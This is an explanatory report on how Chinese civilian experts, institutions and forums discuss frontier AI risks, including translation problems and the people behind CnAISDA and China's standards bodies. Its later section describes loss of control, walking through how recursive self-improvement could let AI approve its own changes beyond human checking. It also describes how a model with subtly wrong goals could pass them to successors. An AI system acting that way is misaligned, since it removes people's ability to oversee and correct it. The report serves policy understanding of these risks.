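# What Chinese civilian experts say about the risks of frontier AI

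## Who counts as a civilian expert in China, and how can outsiders learn what they think?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any time. Chinese and American companies build most of them, so any worldwide limit on them would need both governments' support. Foreign readers therefore want to know whether people in China see the same dangers as people elsewhere. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the first public concern among China's leading scientists and scholars to about 2020. By late 2023, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, was signing warnings of catastrophe with the Western pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

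The dangers are of three kinds. The first is loss of control (失控), in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The second is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon. This category also includes proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. The third is military escalation, in which a crisis or conflict becomes more violent, possibly against the wishes of both sides. AI could cause this if, for example, one government mistook a malfunction in the other's software for an attack.

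### Civilian, military and state-aligned speakers

Civilian experts are Chinese scientists, scholars, think-tank analysts and company researchers who do not work for the armed forces or a defence firm. Military writers belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and publish in its newspaper, PLA Daily, and its journals. State-aligned publications come from government bodies, ministries' think tanks or party-run media, and express the state's views or views close to them. Civilian experts have more influence than a foreigner might expect. Company executives dominate the American debate on AI policy, but in China, according to Sheehan, academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies.

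Sorting experts by employer works less well in practice than in theory. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) publishes reports that resemble a think tank's, but it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so its texts count as state-aligned. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers comment on texts including a CAICT white paper, an academic article and a vice-minister's remarks. Creemers finds that the writers all think in the same way, describing the technology, weighing its benefits and risks, and then advising the authorities on how to steer it. He calls such people "state-adjacent experts".

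Some civilian experts have also held government posts or advised the government. Fu Ying was a vice minister of foreign affairs before she moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's committee that wrote a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021. Among the universities that do defence research, seven, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, do so much of it that foreign analysts call them the Seven Sons of National Defence. A computer scientist at one of these seven is employed as a civilian but may be working on a military contract.

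Some American analysts would drop the civilian category. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The report rightly warns that the party can put pressure on people in all three, but that doesn't reliably predict what they will say. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, three experts from institutions that depend on the state disagreed in public. Gao Wen, who directs a major research laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

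### Anquan: safety or security?

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety from accidents and security from attackers. Officials also use it for "content security", the policing of politically sensitive topics. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, chose "security" for the official English title of a standard on generative AI. In its translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, CSET at Georgetown University used "safety" in most of the text because it judged that the standard dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. When translating a draft AI law, CSET chose between the two words case by case. The ChinAI newsletter prints both, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

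Anquan can mean "safety" or "security", and the translation a foreign reader chooses can reverse their conclusion. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Ten of the seventeen companies had contributed to a national standard, also on anquan, that the internet regulator released three months later. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's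 suggested some, mixed with official talking points.

Colville gives strong evidence of what the regulator tests for, but it does not settle what the companies meant by their pledge. A single document can use anquan in both senses, so quoting it selectively can support either reading. For example, Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI. These forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, and also require providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves.

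Context can help clarify what Chinese officials mean by AI anquan (safety or security), but only up to a point. In July 2024, the Party leadership called for oversight of AI anquan in a passage on public emergencies, after food, drug and biological safety. AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, though later official commentaries left him unsure which ones. Context also matters for the word "controllable". Party leaders have long asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and for years the context suggested that they mainly meant national control over the technology, not preventing AI from escaping human control.

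### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI?

The term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) is even harder to translate. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English translations: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level across most tasks. General-purpose AI can mean any model that handles many kinds of work, which today's chatbots already do.

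In March 2026, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's policy outline to 2030, mentioned general AI in half a sentence. WKO's *15th Five-Year Plan* translates the clause as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) read it differently. Paul Triolo took it as support for exploring AGI, while Johanna Costigan saw a modest, long-term interest in "general-purpose" AI. A post on the web forum LessWrong was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, and commenters soon objected that it relied on a disputable translation.

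Some accounts of Chinese strategy depend on whether the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) really means that. Matthew Johnson argued in Jamestown's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* in October 2025 that AGI had become an explicit policy goal. Six months later Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have the best argument for the AGI reading. They told Kuo in an interview, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. Writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

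That is good evidence about writers who add the English letters "AGI", but weaker evidence about official texts that do not. Johnson, for instance, counts a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as a step towards AGI, but the phrase he quotes from it contrasts "general large models" with "industry-specific large models", which is a distinction between kinds of product. A sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate on whether China is racing to AGI, points out that after the Politburo used the term, a People's Daily article similarly explained it as the opposite of specialised AI. So a reader needs to check for a nearby definition or contrast, or for the letters "AGI", before concluding that a Chinese author means human-level machines.

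### What public statements leave out

Chinese experts cannot say whatever they like. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how the Party's publicity department blocks news stories with late-night text messages to editors. Scholars mostly restrain themselves. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experienced scholars avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable freedom to speak on questions the leadership has not yet decided, and what they say then is some indication of what they think. Silence is harder to interpret. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) cautions against mistaking the absence of visible opposition to AI in China for public consensus.

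Apart from censorship, experts' own motives can also shape what they say. Logogram suspects that some experts talk about AI safety to present themselves as part of a global class of farsighted technologists, especially when their interest is recent and shallow. Others have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned about unreliable AI for years, but he is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

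People abroad often suspect that the warnings are a show for foreigners. Logogram responds that most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and that many are speeches to purely Chinese audiences with no publicity in English. This is persuasive for those speeches, but it doesn't address the essays and joint declarations that appear in English, which are what most foreigners read.

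Private conversations used to provide a check on all this, but there are fewer of them now. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites a study that found US-Chinese collaboration in AI research peaked in 2019, and quotes a New York University academic who sees "very few, if any" collaborations today. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that in 2026 top researchers at private AI companies began receiving requests to hand in their passports. Documents are also getting scarcer. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that the standards body has become less transparent, and War on the Rocks reports that the PLA no longer updates or releases major doctrinal texts that foreign scholars relied on.

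Outsiders are left with public texts, and there are so many that the problem is choosing which to read. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) criticized journalists for amplifying the Chinese sources that are easiest to find, whatever their authority. Its example was a Guardian headline about taking Taiwan by force, which was based on an editorial in the Global Times, a tabloid. *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* (Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy, 2021) proposed collecting the work of scholars who have observable influence on policy, using a procedure that other analysts can inspect.

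Writers on AI risk tend to quote the most worried people. Wasil and Durgin, for example, collected Chinese statements by searching for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and using the results to find further keywords, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, getting AI to do what people intend). They concentrated on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and gave priority to officials, senior academics and experts at leading companies. They did the same for the United States, and found that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AGI, "intelligence explosions" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and systems that escape human control.

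The collection proves that prominent Chinese figures have voiced these worries, which some Westerners doubted. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree, because a search for worried statements would find some in any country. Wasil and Durgin are open about this limit. They call their method subjective, say they don't try to cover debates about how likely the risks are, and attribute existential fears to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars, a phrase that isn't in the abstract.

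The Chinese half of the collection is also mixed. Seven of its twelve quotations come from two state documents, and only five from scientists. One of the five is Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The most alarming quotation comes from a 2021 paper by Peking University computer scientists, who wrote that after an intelligence explosion "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In Sheehan's account of the paper, this holds unless people take sufficient countermeasures, a condition missing from the quotation. Gao Wen, who told the Shanghai conference that AGI was far off, co-wrote the paper.

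### Sorting three texts

How to interpret any Chinese text on AI risk depends largely on who employs the author, who reviewed the text, and who was supposed to read it. The table applies these questions to an essay by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026); a January 2025 PLA Daily article, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"; and the first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024.

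| Text | Employer | Review | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua essay | A university think tank | CISS, as publisher | Foreign policy experts, in English |
| PLA Daily article | The PLA's National Defense University | Editors who check for agreement with military and Party positions | Mainly serving soldiers and armed police, in Chinese |
| TC260 framework | A state standards committee | The committee, under the internet regulator's guidance | Companies first, then foreign governments and institutions, in Chinese and English |

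Xiao writes as a civilian, but her essay is close to diplomacy. CISS says its purpose is to offer policy suggestions for decision-making, and since 2019 it has held 14 rounds of Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI with the Brookings Institution. The essay shows which dangers a well-connected scholar thinks Americans and Chinese can discuss. She asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but makes no such request of Beijing, so the essay cannot show what she would criticise at home or what she tells Chinese officials. The label "Tsinghua" also needs checking, because another author in the collection, Qi Haotian, teaches at Peking University, according to the version of his essay published as Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*.

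By contrast, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote their PLA Daily article for Chinese soldiers, so diplomacy had little influence on what they said. After the first mention, they also use the English letters "AGI", which avoids the problem of translating the term. The article ran in a discussion section, so it is evidence of which questions military editors considered fit for officers to debate, but not of doctrine or of what the PLA is building.

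Of the three, the framework carries the most authority and reveals the least about what any individual thinks. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) opens with a reference to promoting consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the framework as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. When the second version came out, also in both Chinese and English, an official whose comments appear in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presented it as helping international cooperation. The framework therefore shows which risks Chinese regulators were willing to name to domestic and foreign audiences. Other sources are needed to learn who argued for or against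 including a risk, and whether companies have changed anything as a result.

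## Through which institutions and channels do these experts speak?

Most Chinese experts on the dangers of frontier AI speak from universities. In July 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*. The report lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia also counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, though these figures measure research output rather than influence.

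Few experts work independently, partly because they lack funding. Foreign non-profits can fund work in China only if they register an office there or go through a Chinese partner's bank account. Nick Corvino, who has written about the field for ChinaTalk, says independent safety researchers have "basically no money", though EconoTimes found no figures on how much funding they receive.

A university post gives experts access to officials but also constrains their research. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals.

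### Universities and policy centres

The most prominent experts work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in centres with different audiences. Fu Ying leads CISS, the security centre that holds the Track 2 talks with Brookings. Xue Lan leads the Institute for AI International Governance, which advises on Chinese AI rules, analyses other countries' rules and organises international conferences. He is also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme that takes about 80 per cent of its students from outside China. Andrew Yao heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, a computer science institute where many people now at China's leading AI start-ups trained.

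In Shanghai, the university centres work more on diplomacy and development. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance opened in July 2025 at the city's large annual World AI Conference. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) listed its tasks as "capacity building" and coordinating policy, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The centre has an international advisory board, and its foreign co-chair, Nicholas Dirks of the New York Academy of Sciences, appeared in CCTV Finance's *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026). A year after the opening, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026) reviewed developments since the conference's 2025 action plan.

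Song Haitao runs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He also directs a UN-affiliated centre for industrial AI that works with more than 30 countries, and he has helped to write national standards for AI in robots. In July 2024 the university posted a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Xue was the lead drafter.

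### Laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

Shanghai AI Lab, under its director Zhou Bowen, trains large models and also tests other developers' models. Its researchers co-wrote about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's count. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, call the lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier AI in China. They argue that its experience building models helps it test them, because testers need to understand a model's training and internal workings as well as its answers. The lab's OpenCompass system runs hundreds of standard tests on Chinese and foreign models.

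The lab speaks to foreign researchers in technical terms they already use. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the lab ran some tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, noticed its methods converging with British and American ones. But the lab may be testing its competitors, and Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release.

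Two institutions in Beijing have similar names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research centre that hosts a prestigious annual conference with Chinese and foreign speakers. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Talking to BAAI remains legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage it. The separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works like a safety institute for the city. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and briefed the UN Security Council on AI in 2023.

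Graylin and colleagues see a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and Beijing decides which risks to test for. This is roughly right, but two Beijing groups, Zeng's and Yao's team at Tsinghua, have also produced their own sets of tests.

### Concordia AI

Ng works at Concordia AI, which she describes in *AI Policy in China* as a "Beijing based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance". Its chief executive is Brian Tse. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese debates on AI safety comes from Concordia's English-language newsletter, which summarises Chinese speeches, papers and regulations. Concordia also tests models, holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Ng helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

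Concordia both observes the field and participates in it. For example, it wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab and then covered the framework's release in its newsletter. China Media Project calls Concordia one of the "well-connected groups" that amplify China's promises, and wants readers to judge the country by observable results instead.

The warning is fair, but Concordia AI's reporting is often critical. Its *Special Edition* (2025), on that year's World AI Conference, called Chinese companies' disclosures about their safety practices "relatively generic" and pointed out that nobody had named a government body to carry out the conference's action plan. The newsletter is most useful for finding Chinese texts, which a reader can then check. It is weaker evidence of how much those texts matter, because Concordia selects the ones about safety.

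### CAICT

CAICT is part of the industry ministry, but civilian experts work with it because it can turn ideas about risk into tests or pledges for companies. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT, and Wei Kai directs its AI institute.

CAICT has tested models for several years. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, describe an early platform, Fangsheng, that checked answers for violence, gender bias and offences against "public order and morality". In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to the risks it tests for, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. Companies register to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has usually published the results without company names, which spares weak performers embarrassment but prevents outsiders from comparing firms.

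It also reaches companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which organized the December 2024 pledge signed by seventeen companies. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to join international discussions on safety. Concordia counted five new signatories on the pledge's website, in addition to the original seventeen. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, so it is unclear whether all the original companies agreed to the new text.

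### CnAISDA: a network to represent China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links many of these institutions. Its history begins in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July, the Party leadership called for AI oversight, which some observers took as a sign that an institute was coming.

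Singer and colleagues recount that several groups then seemed to compete for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent China's national safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founders:

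- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Singer and colleagues were surprised that the network includes CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry, because CCID has done little on AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development. The network design also let the government avoid choosing among the rival bids.

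Fu Ying became CnAISDA's main public voice. She announced it in Paris and wrote about it in the *South China Morning Post*, although Singer and colleagues did not find her name on its website. Its other leaders include Yao, who brings scientific prestige; Xue, who has experience advising the government; and Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Wei Kai. CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

CnAISDA's main job is to speak for China abroad. In October 2025, it had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and came to employ more than 100 people. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but it does not. It organises meetings, such as a closed-door evening event in Shanghai in July 2026 on methods for testing frontier AI and mutual recognition of safety standards. More than 70 people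 attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order and calls the body a research network. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

CnAISDA's relationship to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that its founders had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Neither said which department provided the support or whether any department can give CnAISDA instructions. Singer and colleagues had already suggested the commission as a possible backer, and Huo's speech is consistent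 with this but doesn't prove it. Two of the eight founders belong to the industry ministry, which also helps regulate AI.

The Institute for AI International Governance describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, but foreign officials cannot tell from CnAISDA's public record whether its statements would bind any Chinese ministry.

### Routes into the state

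Technical standards offer experts a more direct route to the government. On 20 March 2026, the standards committee TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen. An earlier group had handled the subject together with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. The new group's four vice-chairs all come from state bodies: CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team (CNCERT), a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

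At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026. Concordia's list of them includes data security, AI companions, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most of the priorities concern products already in use, and none mentions loss of control. Zhou now has a formal position from which to propose standards for future models, but he shares it with officials who have other priorities.

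The most senior audience is the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, who hold occasional study sessions where an outside expert may lecture. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them at their second session on AI, in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

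Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina that outsiders see only summaries of these sessions. In July 2025 Zheng told the World AI Conference that AI that directs its own training might develop beyond human control. Concordia knew of no earlier public remarks by him on such risks. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the speech is weak evidence of what the leaders heard, because it came three months after the briefing and included only one slide on safety.

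Experts also advise ministries. Zeng, for instance, sits on the national AI governance committee that Xue once chaired. Legal scholars write whole draft laws, hoping the government will adopt parts of them. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have done this for some time, and both drew attention to extreme risks in spring 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports a third proposal, from Nanjing University. The government has not said whether it will pass a general AI law, so these drafts mainly show what scholars want.

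A famous foreigner can also help these experts meet senior officials. Before the 2025 World AI Conference, Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton in a meeting with Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. The official account mentions safety but not the particular risks they discussed.

### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai since 2018, is partly a diplomatic summit and partly a trade fair. The 2026 conference drew more than 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the conference's programme has followed Shanghai's industrial plans and, since 2022, China's proposals for global governance.

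Safety became more prominent at the conference in 2025. CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main events to focus on the subject. A Shanghai vice-mayor opened it, and Yao, Xue and Yu spoke alongside Hinton and Bengio. Among the more than 100 smaller forums, Concordia counted 16 on AI safety and governance, only one more than the year before.

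In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening address for the first time, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His presence made any misstep more serious for everyone who spoke after him. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy who attended, told DigiChina that officials and academics "used careful language on stage", while discussions at smaller forums went deeper into questions such as the legal status of AI agents.

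Experts are not always cautious on stage. Yao said at the 2024 conference that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. But he has unusual standing, and Xi has praised him in a public letter, so his bluntness doesn't show how freely a junior researcher could speak.

Graylin and colleagues report that, in conversations away from the stage at the 2026 conference, Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules and found the existing rules burdensome. Someone who heard only the speeches on safety would probably have missed this.

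### The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference holds its annual summit in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai. It became an international organisation in 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, CNCERT and the GSMA, a global association of mobile phone companies.

The World Internet Conference does most of its work on frontier AI in a specialised committee co-chaired by Zeng Yi. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the safety programme. On 20 March 2026 the committee discussed a planned report on frontier AI risks with more than 50 experts in Beijing and online (World Internet Conference, 2026). The participants came from international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax. The organisers planned to publish the report at the 2026 Wuzhen summit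 and a new one every year after that.

At the World Internet Conference, experts can discuss extreme risks with foreigners, but their proposals tend to stay close to Chinese diplomacy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier proposal from a conference committee that put the United Nations at the centre of governing frontier AI, which is also the arrangement the Chinese government prefers. Wei Kai and John Higgins, chair of the International Association for AI Governance, lead the committee's programme on technical standards, according to a notice from the World Internet Conference (2026).

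The same people appear in many of these channels:

| Expert | Main institution | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Leader in CnAISDA; adviser to the State Council and the World Internet Conference's AI committee |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; leader in CnAISDA; co-chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee |
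| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab | Leader in CnAISDA; chair of TC260's AI safety working group |
| Wei Kai | CAICT | Leader in CnAISDA; vice-chair of TC260's working group and the World Internet Conference's AI committee |

Similar warnings from several organisations may therefore come from the same few people. The overlap also helps foreign researchers, because a researcher who meets Wei Kai at an international event is talking to someone who helps write China's standards.

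### The United Nations and unofficial talks

The experts best known for their warnings do not always represent the Chinese AI community abroad. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Concordia describes both as mainly interested in applying AI, building capacity and strengthening institutions, though Wang signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on safety risks.

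Track 2 dialogues deal with more sensitive subjects. CISS and Brookings, for example, have held rounds on AI and national security since October 2019. Former officials take part because they know how their governments think but no longer speak for them. They can explore an idea that a serving diplomat might have to reject, but they cannot commit either government to it.

Participants have also compiled joint glossaries of AI terms. Without them, two delegations could agree on a sentence containing an ambiguous word such as anquan, but understand it differently.

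Other groups have copied the format for particular problems. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Concordia, the two Tsinghua policy centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. The same partners met again alongside the Munich Security Conference in 2026 to discuss how countries should prepare for crises caused by advanced AI. The Shanghai workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets experts speak more freely, but outsiders cannot attribute any view expressed there to a particular Chinese participant.

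## What do they say about losing control of AI?

Seven of China's best-known AI scientists have spoken publicly about losing control of AI, and their concerns differ. Zhang Bo thinks people already have too little control, because nobody can explain how modern AI reaches its answers. Zheng Nanning worries about AI that runs its own training. Zeng Yi worries about a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that has no reason to care about humans. Zhou Bowen complains that research on safety has fallen behind research on capability. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, has made several of these arguments at different times. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, have signed stark joint warnings but have said less in their own words about how people would lose control.

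### AI that nobody can explain

In a 2022 speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said.

As Logogram recounts, Zhang divides AI into generations. Early systems followed rules that people wrote and could read, but these systems were rigid and could do little. Today's systems learn from data and can do far more, but they fail unpredictably and their makers can't explain why. Zhang hopes a third generation will solve this problem by combining written knowledge with learning from data. He also thinks a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent, so people cannot make it obey them completely, and better design may not change that.

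Zhang uses "lost control" in a weak sense. His main examples at the time were biased algorithms and fraud using faked video, and the owners of such systems can still switch them off. The weak sense still matters for the strong one, because if people can't explain what a simple system is doing, they will struggle to check what a more capable one is trying to do.

Huang connected the two in a 2021 paper with Gao Wen and five other researchers. They named three sources of danger from AGI: models that people cannot interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper's treatment of consciousness confused. The researchers recommend developing human-like consciousness in AI, apparently meaning an ability to learn efficiently, but elsewhere they treat consciousness as the quality that would let AI evade human control.

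### How AI could improve itself beyond human control

Zheng's warning is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. It could happen in these steps:

1. Researchers train a model that can write software and run experiments.
2. They use it to help build its successor. It might write training exercises, propose changes to the successor's design or grade the successor's answers.
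3. The successor is better at AI research, so the next round takes less time or achieves more.
4. People check a shrinking share of the work, because there is too much of it and it moves too fast. Eventually AI proposes, tests and approves the changes itself.

By the last step, people may no longer have time to notice a problem and intervene. Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. If a model's goals differ slightly from those its makers intended, and that model grades its successor, the successor may learn the wrong goals too.

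How fast this goes depends on what slows each round down. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fits into two years. But if every round also includes three months of experiments that AI cannot shorten, no round takes less than three months, so progress is fast but people have some time to react.

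At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng described a move towards "intent-driven" AI, which understands a goal, makes its own plans and works with other AI agents. According to Concordia AI, he argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it was in charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rush to deploy AI gain a temporary advantage, but are likely to weaken human oversight and their ability to explain what the AI does. Competition might therefore lead people to stop checking AI's work even while they are still able to.

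As early as 2015, Huang listed recursive self-improvement among the strengths of a future machine brain. He was mostly hopeful then and thought a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted that nobody knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". The 2021 paper was much more pessimistic and warned of an intelligence explosion.

### Self-improvement under other names

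American AI companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research produces the next generation of models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that Chinese laboratories do similar work but call it something else. Qian gives two main examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and said the system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive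 self-improvement (递归自我改进).

Qian doesn't think the laboratories are hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and state-backed laboratories describe their work in the language of government programmes.

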